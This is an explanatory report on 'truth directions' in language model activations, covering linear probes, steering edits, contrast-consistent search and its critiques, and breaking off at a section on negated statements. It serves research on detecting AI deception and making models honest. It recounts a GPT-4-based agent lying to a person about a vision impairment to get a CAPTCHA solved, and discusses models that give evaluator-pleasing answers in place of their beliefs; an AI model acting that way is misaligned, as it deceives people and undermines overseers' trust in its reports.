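# Truth directions as targets for making language models honest

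## What a truth direction is and what it might encode

A large language model is a computer program that takes in some words and calculates how likely each possible next word is, producing long lists of numbers as intermediate steps. In many models, these lists differ in a regular way between true and false statements. If we picture each list as a point in space, the true statements lie towards one end of a straight line and the false ones towards the other. The vector pointing along this line from false to true is the model's *truth direction*.

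AI safety researchers are interested in truth directions because they want models to be honest. If the direction marks what a model takes to be true, engineers could check the model's output against it, or edit the model so that its output matches. But the name "truth direction" comes from how people find the vector, which is by sorting true sentences from false ones. Inside the model, the vector might represent truth, the model's own belief, what most people think, or what the character the model is playing thinks. The same edit would have a different effect in each case.

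### Activations, probes and steering

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, and then each token's list passes through a small neural network (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The layer adds its results to a running total called the *residual stream*, which is the next layer's input. An *activation*, written **h** below, is the list of numbers in the residual stream for one token at one layer. In a real model, it has thousands of entries.

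A token's activation can only reflect that token and the ones before it. The activation for "The" in "The Earth is round" therefore cannot reflect anything about roundness. Only the last token's activation can reflect the whole sentence, which is why *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), like much of the work before it, uses that activation.

The tool for taking such readings is a *probe*. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the procedure: run sentences through a finished model, collect the activations, and train a separate, much smaller classifier to predict some property of each sentence from its activation. The probe never sees the sentence itself. A *linear* probe does about the simplest thing one can do with a list of numbers. It multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results:

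score = **w**·**h** = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. A score of zero becomes 0.5, large positive scores approach 1 and large negative scores approach 0. When the property is "true or false", the list of weights **w** is the truth direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first subtract the average activation from every activation and give the probe no constant term, so the dividing line is at zero and only the direction of **w** determines which side a score falls on.

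Suppose activations had only two entries, and take **w** = (0.8, 0.6). The activations here are invented.

| Statement | Activation **h** | Score **w**·**h** | After the logistic function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, −1) | 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Seven is larger than two | (−1, 3) | −0.8 + 1.8 = 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Two is larger than seven | (1, −3) | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Paris is in Egypt | (−3, 1) | −2.4 + 0.6 = −1.8 | 0.14 |

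Neither entry alone separates the true statements from the false ones. The first entry is lower for the true statement about seven (−1) than for the false one (1), and the second entry is likewise lower for the true statement about Paris than for the false one. The weighted sum classifies all four statements correctly. Truth can therefore lie along a direction even though no single number in the activation represents it.

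Researchers often grade a probe by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. The example has four pairs of a true and a false statement, and **w** ranks all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1. A probe that used only the first entry would rank three of the four correctly and get 0.75. Random guessing gets 0.5 on average. Flipping the sign of **w** would reverse the ranking of every pair and give an AUROC of 0, although the flipped probe would have exactly as much information as the original. An AUROC near 0 therefore means that the ranking is reversed.

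A direction can also serve to change a model. *Steering* adds a multiple of some direction to the activation while the model runs. In the notation of *Angular Steering* (2025),

**h′** = **h** + α**d**

where **d** is a direction of length 1 and α sets the strength. The weights (0.8, 0.6) happen to have length 1, so they can play the part of **d**. With α = 2, the activation of "Two is larger than seven" moves from (1, −3) to (2.6, −1.8). Its score rises from −1 to 1, and the probe now puts the sentence among the true ones. The remaining layers carry on from the altered activation. Whether the model's output changes is a separate matter, because it depends on what those layers do with that part of the activation. Belinkov makes the general point about probes: good performance shows that an activation contains some information, and leaves open whether the model uses it.

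### Why an internal target

One reason to look inside a model is that its output can conflict with what it has worked out. Marks and Tegmark recall an incident from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. An agent built on that model was trying to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and told the person that it had a vision impairment. In its private notes it had written "I should not reveal that I am a robot". Those notes revealed the lie, but a model may write no notes, or notes that do not reflect how it reached its answer.

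Researchers can use money to find out what a person believes. They can offer the person a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and see which bet they take. Or they can pay for forecasts by a rule under which the person expects to earn most by stating their real degree of confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that neither method works on a language model, which cannot collect the money and may not care about it. But unlike psychologists, researchers studying a language model have complete access to its internals. They can read every activation, change one entry, run the same input again and compare the results.

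Developers may reward a system for correct answers in the hope that it will learn to report its beliefs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback based only on behaviour cannot guarantee this, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that gives whatever answer its evaluator would judge to be true earns the same reward in training as one that reports its beliefs, and the two differ only on later questions that the evaluator gets wrong. The proof assumes that the training method does not favour one system over another when both perform equally well. The theorem does not rule out methods that act on activations, because they are not limited to behaviour. Researchers who target a truth direction hope, roughly, to find where the model represents a statement as true or false and make what it says match.

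### Honesty and truthfulness

The hope needs a clearer statement of what the edit should achieve. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three properties that everyday talk runs together:

- A system is *truthful* if, for every statement S, it states S only if S is true.
- A system is *honest* if, for every statement S, it states S only if it believes S.
- A system is *undeluded* if, for every statement S, it believes S only if S is true.

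Honesty makes a system truthful only if its beliefs are true. Suppose a small model has mixed up two capitals and believes that Bucharest, the capital of Romania, is the capital of Hungary. If someone asks it for the capital of Hungary and it answers "Bucharest", the answer is false but honest, because it matches the model's belief. The model would be dishonest if it answered "Budapest" to mislead the questioner, even though that answer is correct.

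Friedl and colleagues define truthfulness and honesty for systems that hold beliefs in degrees. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if no other answer is more probable according to the system's own picture of the world, given what it has observed. If the muddled model assigns a probability of 0.7 to Bucharest and 0.3 to Budapest, "Bucharest" is its honest answer. A system can always be honest in this sense by reporting its best guess, but it may lack the knowledge to be truthful. *Representation Engineering* (2023) points out that a false output can come from a lack of capability or from dishonesty, and a test that only checks facts cannot distinguish the two.

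People disagree about whether to aim for truthfulness or honesty. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because one can check it without deciding what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also worry that a system required to be honest but rewarded for stating a falsehood could satisfy both demands by coming to believe it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) objects that the usual definition of honesty is too thin, because someone can believe every word they say and still act dishonestly, for instance by telling less than the conversation requires. This is a fair objection to how the word is defined, but the thin definition is enough for judging a truth direction, because a probe that scores single statements could at best show whether the model believes each one, not what it left out.

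A truth direction must encode the model's beliefs, including its false ones, if the goal is an honest model, and the facts if the goal is a truthful one.

### Four readings and a rival

There are four hypotheses about what a truth direction encodes, and this report calls them readings.

On the *truth reading*, the direction encodes what is true. Taken strictly, this is a strong claim, since the activation would have to carry the right answer even when the model gives the wrong one to every neutral phrasing of the question. The claim could still hold, because the sentence "Budapest is the capital of Hungary" will have appeared many times in the muddled model's training text, and some trace of it could remain in the activations without affecting the output.

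On the *belief reading*, the direction encodes what the model takes to be true. There is no agreed account of what counts as belief in a language model. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief behaviourally, as the answer it gives when it is not under pressure to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. Herrmann and Levinstein look for belief in the model's internal representations, and count a representation as belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements. It should be accurate where one would expect the model to know the answer, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform in how it works across subjects, and used by the model in deciding what to output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding, on which a pattern of activations represents something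 only if it can also misrepresent it. The paper does not adopt this criterion, but the criterion fits belief well. If the direction encodes belief, it should be wrong wherever the model is wrong.

On the *common-opinion reading*, the direction encodes what people commonly believe. Models learn by predicting what people wrote, and keeping track of what people think, whether or not it is true, helps them do that.

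The *speaker reading* says that the direction encodes what the current speaker believes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes language models as something like authors, who can simulate many characters, including the AI assistant. To continue a story about two rival colleagues, a model has to represent what each of them knows. On this view, it makes sense to talk about the assistant's beliefs as we would about those of a character in a novel, and whether the underlying model has beliefs is a separate question. A character's beliefs can also plainly contradict reality, as do those of the conspiracy theorist that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example.

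The statement "Paris is in France" is true, the model represents it as true, people commonly believe it, and so does the default assistant. All four readings therefore predict a high score. Telling the readings apart requires statements that meet some of these conditions but not others, and three kinds are enough.

Statements that the model is wrong about can help show whether a direction encodes truth or belief. If a model mistakenly believes that Bucharest is the capital of Hungary, that statement should score low if the direction encodes truth and high if it encodes belief.

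Popular misconceptions can help test whether a truth direction encodes common opinion rather than something else. For example, many people think that humans use only ten per cent of their brains. If a model consistently answers that this is false, a high score for the claim would suggest that the direction encodes common opinion, and a low score would be evidence against that.

The speaker reading predicts different scores from the other readings when a model plays a character who believes a claim the model rejects. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, use the example of a model that states that the Earth orbits the Sun but asserts the opposite when playing Aristotle. In that role, "The Sun orbits the Earth" should score high only if the direction follows the speaker. They test falsehoods that a historical figure would have accepted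 and, as a control, falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. If the role raised both kinds of scores equally, that would indicate a general shift in the probe's scores and would not be evidence about the character's beliefs.

The direction might instead encode the *prescribed answer*, the answer that the prompt or task calls for, regardless of what anybody believes. Prompts ordinarily call for the correct answer, so the prescribed answer usually matches the truth, but the two differ when the task demands a falsehood. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates them with a game in which a model should report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. The rules determine the prescribed answer, so it stays the same even if the model disobeys them.

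An instruction to lie will separate this hypothesis from the speaker reading, because a speaker who says on request that Paris is in Egypt still believes it is in France. Role-play will not separate them, because a prompt to play Aristotle calls for Aristotle's answers.

The table gives the score each hypothesis predicts. In the first three rows, the prompt is a plain question about whether the statement is true, and the speaker is the default assistant, which we assume shares the model's beliefs and mistakes.

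| Statement and setting | Truth | Belief | Common opinion | Speaker | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy fact: "Paris is in France" | high | high | high | high | high |
| Fact the model has wrong: "Bucharest is the capital of Hungary" | low | high | low | high | low |
| Misconception the model sees through: "Humans use only ten per cent of their brains" | low | low | high | low | low |
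| Claim of a role-played character: "The Sun orbits the Earth", with Aristotle speaking | low | low | low | high | high |
| Instruction to answer wrongly: "Paris is in France" | high | high | high | high | low |

No two columns are the same, so if a direction encoded exactly one of these things, its scores on the five rows would show which one. A real direction might instead encode a blend of, for example, belief and common opinion, and produce middling scores in the third row. It could also encode something that the table leaves out. Herrmann and Levinstein mention whether a statement is both true and easy to verify online, and whether the scientific community accepts it.

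### Why accuracy on easy facts cannot decide

Only the last four rows distinguish the hypotheses, but the statements that researchers find easiest to collect belong in the first. Suppose someone collects a thousand easy facts and a thousand easy falsehoods, and fits a probe that sorts them perfectly. They would label each sentence by whether it is true to fit a truth probe, by whether the model believes it to fit a belief probe, and by whether people believe it to fit a common-opinion probe. For these sentences, all three sets of labels are identical, so the same procedure applied to the same activations produces the same weights. The resulting probe will score 100 per cent against each set of labels, and adding another ten thousand easy facts would not change that. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between candidate labels *perfect aliasing*, and makes this argument about truth and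 the prescribed answer.

In the two-entry example, the weights (0.6, 0.8) also sort the four statements correctly, with scores of 1.0 and 1.8 for the true ones and −1.8 and −1.0 for the false ones. Now let "Bucharest is the capital of Hungary" have the activation (3, −3). The original weights give it 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6 and the alternative weights give it 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6, so two probes that both sorted the original four statements correctly disagree about this new one. The problem would remain even if the data allowed only one set of weights. Identical labels leave open what the score of the one fitted probe means and, as Jayabahu notes, do not imply that there are two directions to choose between.

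Researchers cannot easily use harder statements to separate truth from belief and common opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that someone has to label the statements, so their truth must be settled and unambiguous, and the model must be in a position to know it. That excludes "humans have free will", most forecasts and much of economics. The remaining statements are mostly ones educated people already agree on, so the requirements that make a dataset trustworthy also make truth, belief and common opinion coincide on it. Marks and Tegmark, who built their datasets from simple and uncontroversial statements, say they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed".

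Consistency checks also fail to distinguish truth from common opinion. One such check requires a probe to give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, which needs no labels. But people who believe that Paris is in France also reject the claim that it is not, so common opinion passes the check about as well as truth does.

Some separating statements are easier to find than others. Popular misconceptions are plentiful, but facts that the model has wrong take more work to find, because the tester must know the right answer and also have evidence, independent of the probe, that the model believes the wrong one. Such facts should also become scarcer as models improve. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable and informed system gives honest answers exactly when it gives truthful ones. The independent evidence usually comes from asking the model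 neutral questions, as Ren and colleagues do. This works well enough for a model that has no reason to hide anything, but it may fail for a model that does, and the tester would then record the wrong belief in the table. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further and treats honesty as operationally undefined wherever researchers have no insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true.

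## Fitting a truth direction

To fit a truth direction, a researcher chooses some statements, picks the layer and token to read, fits a probe, and checks whether the direction affects the model's output. Marks and Tegmark did all of this on LLaMA-2, Meta's 2023 family of language models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) still uses the two methods that Marks and Tegmark compared for fitting a direction from labels.

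### Choosing statements

Marks and Tegmark built each of their main datasets from a single sentence template, so the statements in each dataset differ in little besides the names or numbers and whether they are true. Where they report it, the last column below gives the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text.

| Dataset | Template | Truth and text probability |
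|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of … is in … | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The city of … is not in … | −0.63 |
| Translations | The Spanish word … means … | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word … does not mean … | −0.89 |
| Number comparisons | … is larger than … / … is smaller than … | – |
| Likely | Non-factual text with a probable or improbable last token | – |

Small choices in building a dataset can affect what a probe learns. If most sentences ending in "China" were true, a probe could score well by detecting the last word. Marks and Tegmark therefore chose the countries in false statements in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted Spanish words with more than one good English equivalent. They used only numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine because an earlier LLaMA model represented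 the gap between one and ten as much larger than the gap between fifty and sixty, and differences in size would have dominated the plots.

A probe fitted on the cities dataset could be detecting plausibility rather than truth. Language models learn by predicting text, so they can be expected to represent how plausible a sentence is, and a true sentence about a city is usually plausible. Negation reverses this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although "France" would make the sentence false.

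The "likely" dataset addresses the same worry by providing training data from which a probe can learn plausibility but not truth. It consists of text fragments that LLaMA-13B generated, such as the start of a forum question about programming, each ending in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. A probe fitted on this dataset classified the Spanish translations well but did worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false. So plausibility is a different feature from truth, and a researcher can check which of the two a probe has learned.

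Marks and Tegmark also fitted some probes on a dataset combined with its opposite, such as statements about cities with their negations. If the model represents how closely two names are associated, that feature is high for both true affirmative statements and false negated ones, so it no longer predicts the label on the combined data.

### Finding the layer and token

Marks and Tegmark used *patching*, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another, to find out which activations matter. Their prompt gave two statements about cities, labelled TRUE and FALSE, and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the model on a second prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and stored all the activations. Then they ran the Chicago prompt again, swapped in the Toronto activation for one token at one layer,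 and let the rest of the computation continue. They recorded how far the swap moved the model's output from FALSE towards TRUE, and repeated this for every token at every layer.

Three groups of activations affected the model's verdict. One probably just represents the city. Another already holds the model's answer, since converting those activations directly into words gives "true" or "TRUE". The third is over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where activations can reflect the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that this group stores whether the statement is true, and took their readings from its latest layer, which for the 13B model meant the full stop at layer 15. The full stop works better than the last word, where activations sometimes cluster by the word itself, so that all the sentences ending in "China" are grouped together.

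Patching alone does not show that the group stores truth. Toronto is more closely associated with Canada than Chicago is, and an activation that carried only this association would also have shifted the answer. The location also varies between datasets, since the 70B model gathered information over the full stop for cities but not for translations.

When they fitted the probes, Marks and Tegmark gave the model only the statements, without the labelled examples or any question about truth, so whatever the probes found was there without prompting.

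### Two ways to fit a direction from labels

*Logistic regression* is the usual method. It adjusts the weights **w** until the probe gives high probabilities to the true statements and low ones to the false statements. The *mass-mean probe* needs no adjusting. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

**w** = **μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻

The two methods can give different directions even on clean data. As an invented example, suppose a model adds (1, 0) to an activation if a statement is true and (−1, 0) if it is false. The model also represents whether the statement is about Europe, adding (2, 2) if it is and (−2, −2) if it is not.

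| Statement | Activation | Mass-mean score, **w** = (2, 0) | Logistic regression score, **w** = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about Europe | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, about elsewhere | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, about Europe | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, about elsewhere | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0). It misclassifies two of the four statements because the first entry depends on the topic as well as on truth. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second entry from the first. Since the second entry depends only on the topic, the subtraction removes the topic's effect, and all four statements are classified correctly.

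Logistic regression is the better classifier here, but the mass-mean direction is better for editing. The false statement about Europe is at (1, 2) and its true counterpart is at (3, 2), so the step between them is (2, 0), which is exactly the mass-mean direction. Adding the logistic regression direction, (1, −1), instead gives (2, 1). This also raises the logistic regression score from −1 to 1, but partly by halving the "about Europe" component, and the result matches no statement in the data.

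*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) distinguishes the direction that best separates two groups of activations from the direction along which an activation must move to get from one group to the other. The two directions coincide when the model's other features lie at right angles to truth, but can differ otherwise. This matters for editing a model, because probe accuracy measures only how well a direction separates the two groups.

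A mass-mean probe can be used for both classification and edits. To classify new statements of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark multiply **w** by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary within the true group and within the false group. This tilts the dividing line to account for features like the topic, and leaves **w** itself available for edits. They prove that if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the tilted direction matches that of logistic regression. On datasets unlike the training data, they used plain **w**, which classified about as well as logistic regression in the 13B and 70B models but worse in the 7B model.

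### Testing whether the direction affects output

Marks and Tegmark then tried to make the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They gave each model two labelled translation statements followed by an unlabelled one, and added the probe's direction to the activations over the end of the unlabelled statement if it was false, or subtracted it if it was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it would give the average false statement in the training data the same score as the average true one. None of the probes had been trained on translations.

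They measured success by the *normalized indirect effect*. Let D be the probability the model gives to TRUE minus the probability it gives to FALSE, averaged over many statements. For edits to false statements,

effect = (D for edited false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is −0.6 for ordinary false statements and 0.4 for ordinary true ones, and the edit raises the false ones to 0.25, the effect is 0.85/1.0 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means the edit did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model now labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. Each cell below gives the effect of the false-to-true edit, then of the true-to-false edit.

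| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mass-mean | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
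| Likely | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

With cities and negated cities as training data, the mass-mean direction moved the 13B model's verdicts nearly all the way (0.85 and 0.97), while the logistic regression direction moved them much less (0.33 and 0.52). The two probes classified the translations about equally well, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer the direction with the larger effect. In the 70B model, the gap was mostly much smaller, and logistic regression had the larger effect in three cases, all of which involved making the model judge true statements false.

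Adding "smaller than" number comparisons to the training data made the probes more accurate on translations. In the 13B model, however, it also cut the mass-mean effect for false statements from 0.71 to 0.26, a discrepancy Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

The most puzzling result is in the bottom row, where the mass-mean direction comes from the "likely" dataset and so by construction has nothing to do with truth. The probe built on it is generally poor at classifying statements as true or false, yet the direction moved the 13B model's verdicts by 0.70 and 0.54, further than any logistic regression direction did. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the affirmative translations, but they list the result among the questions they could not answer. If they are right about the cause, the other rows are weaker evidence too, because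 part of the 0.85 could come from making a statement seem more plausible rather than true. Negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would have separated the two effects better.

The experiment also tested only one task, labelling someone else's statement as TRUE or FALSE. A direction that controls this label might not control what the model asserts when it writes its own sentences.

### Fitting a direction without labels

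Both methods so far need someone to label the statements, which is a problem if the aim is to learn things a model knows that people do not. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which needs no labels. Part of its appeal was the hope that a probe trained without human labels would be less likely to learn human opinion.

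For each yes-or-no question, CCS builds a *contrast pair* of one text, x⁺, that answers "Yes" and another, x⁻, that answers "No". One of the two is true, but CCS doesn't need a label for which one. The activations of the two texts also differ because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and a probe could easily pick up that difference instead of truth. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation, a step they call normalization.

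A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is the *consistency* loss. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term, the *confidence* loss, pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25.

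To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and outputs "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. But the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both options on the test questions and reported the better accuracy, which uses one bit of information from the labels. They also sketch a way to choose without labels. Researchers who use CCS as a baseline still tend to use labels for this choice. For example, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) picks whichever sign gives the higher AUROC.

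Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. One model had been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS missed.

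A gain of four points is modest. A more interesting result comes from a test in which Burns and colleagues put a string of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping the model would imitate the errors. Most models performed about as well as before, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. A method that reads knowledge rather than output should behave this way, though the evidence comes from a single model. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the input was unfamiliar, not because it copied the mistakes.

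CCS can work only if the model is able to judge whether a statement is true and does so while reading it. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision", which introduced CCS, notes that it is unclear when these conditions hold. The paper did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying, and suggests that the method might need changes to recover whether a text is true instead of what the model says.

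### How much work the consistency loss does

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They subtracted one activation in each contrast pair from the other, then used *principal component analysis* (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences varied most. Using that direction as the probe gave 70.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.2 per cent for CCS. PCA doesn't use the constraint that probabilities add up to 1, so most of the success seems to come from the contrast pairs, which are designed to differ in little apart from truth.

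To see why, Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one of the loss's two terms, using five datasets where CCS does well on LLaMA-2-7B. The confidence term alone gave average accuracies between 81 and 100 per cent, and the consistency term alone gave between 60 and 70 per cent. They explain that a probe can easily satisfy the consistency term by choosing a direction along which the activations hardly vary, since every text then scores near 0.5. The confidence term favours directions with a lot of variation, much as PCA does. CCS should therefore work where truth is one of the biggest differences between the texts, and be erratic elsewhere. Its accuracy averaged 59 per cent on a dataset of everyday causes and effects, and 54 per cent on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

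Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, asked how special the CCS direction is. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because their sign could be chosen freely. Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and found twenty directions with similar accuracy. Burns's reply, which is fair as far as classification goes, was that going from 75 to 95 per cent still removes four errors in five, and that the twenty directions might all sort statements in roughly the same way.

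Another of Roger's results is more worrying for editing. When he removed the CCS direction from UnifiedQA's activations and fitted a new CCS probe, accuracy fell from 92 to 91 per cent. When he instead removed the mass-mean direction, which is the difference between the average true and average false activations, both CCS and logistic regression fell to about chance. The CCS direction also had smaller effects than mass-mean in Marks and Tegmark's interventions. With cities and negated cities as contrast pairs, its effects in the 13B model were 0.31 and 0.73, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 for mass-mean.

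### Why any feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss does not single out truth, although the argument for CCS relied on the assumption that few other features behave consistently under negation. For any yes-or-no property h of the questions, with h = 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it does not, a probe can output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is zero because one of the two outputs is always 0. The loss is therefore as low as it can be, and the probe's answer to every question is h.

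Let h be whether the question contains a digit.

| Question | Correct answer | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The probe has a perfect loss and gets half the answers right, whichever way round one reads it.

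A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any CCS probe and any set of questions, replacing p with 1 − p for both texts in each question's pair reverses the probe's answers to those questions without changing its loss. This requires a small change to the confidence term, which originally rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. With the change, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have the same loss as 0.1 and 0.8.

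These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them. For example, a model may have no direction for "contains a digit" that behaves in the required way. The theorems do remove the theoretical reason for expecting CCS to find truth. Whether it does so in practice depends on which features stand out in the activations, which only experiments can determine.

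### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiments on Chinchilla, a 70B model from DeepMind. They made a contrast pair from each film review by calling it "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts for half the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. On the unaltered reviews, CCS, PCA and k-means clustering all recovered whether the review was favourable. With the extra words, their accuracy at this dropped to chance. PCA and k-means separated the reviews by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, did the same, some of them perfectly.

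A probe that simply detected "Banana" would have a high loss, because both texts in a pair end in the same word and would get the same answer. The probe needs a feature that combines the word with the label, such as one that is +1 when "Banana" goes with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative", and −1 otherwise. This feature takes opposite values within each pair, as the loss requires. Normalization doesn't remove it, because it averages zero over both the "positive" texts and the "negative" ones. Varma, interviewed by Filan for the podcast AXRP, pointed out that truth has the same structure. A label is true if "positive" goes with a favourable review or "negative" with an unfavourable one. A model that computes one such combination may well compute others.

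Because real datasets don't have "Banana" added to them, Farquhar and colleagues next tested opinions. They told the model that Alice is an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's stated opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that the probes had found a representation of what Alice believes, since a feature that only registered whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the label would produce the same result.

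In a subtler version, Alice sorted short texts by topic, and the prompt didn't include her answer for the text in question. It showed her answering correctly except on texts about companies, which she deliberately mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies while doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate.

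Farquhar and colleagues describe these probes as predicting Alice's opinion, but in this story Alice knows the text is about a company and avoids saying so. If the direction encoded what the speaker believes, it should have given the right topic. The result better fits a direction that encodes the answer prescribed by the examples, which call for a wrong topic whenever a company comes up. Either way, about half the probes had found something other than the truth, and their loss did not indicate this.

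The effects were weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training to follow instructions. Its probes clearly tracked Alice's stated opinion only after the prompt had repeated it several times, and the anti-capitalist Alice had no visible effect. Today's chat models are all trained to follow instructions too, so the Chinchilla results may overstate how easily a probe on a current model would pick up something other than truth, though the theorems hold for any model.

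In a post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that they had been excited about CCS and had tried to build a deception detector with it. By then they were more than 95 per cent confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with making AI systems safe, and 70 per cent confident of the same about label-free, consistency-based methods in general. They had also tried to show CCS learning the mistaken beliefs of a political group, but got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. This was the most direct test of whether CCS can pick up the beliefs of simulated characters, yet most of them still put the probability that it can at 90 to 95 per cent, and one put it at 75 per cent.

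Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns partly about how many truth-like features a model has. Burns expected only a few, in which case one could list them all and work out which belongs to the model. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, including the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. They say they would change their minds if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from that of the characters it simulates, or found a loss whose logic picks out the model's own knowledge. An objective way to check whether that knowledge is among the features a method has recovered would also persuade them.

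## Testing the direction on negated statements

Putting "not" into a statement reverses whether it is true and changes little else, so negation is an easy way to test a truth direction. If "Paris is in France" scores high, "Paris is not in France" should score low. Many probes fitted on affirmative statements fail this test, and some rank negated statements almost perfectly backwards, with false ones above true ones. A backwards ranking can help identify what the probe has found instead of truth.

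### Worse than chance

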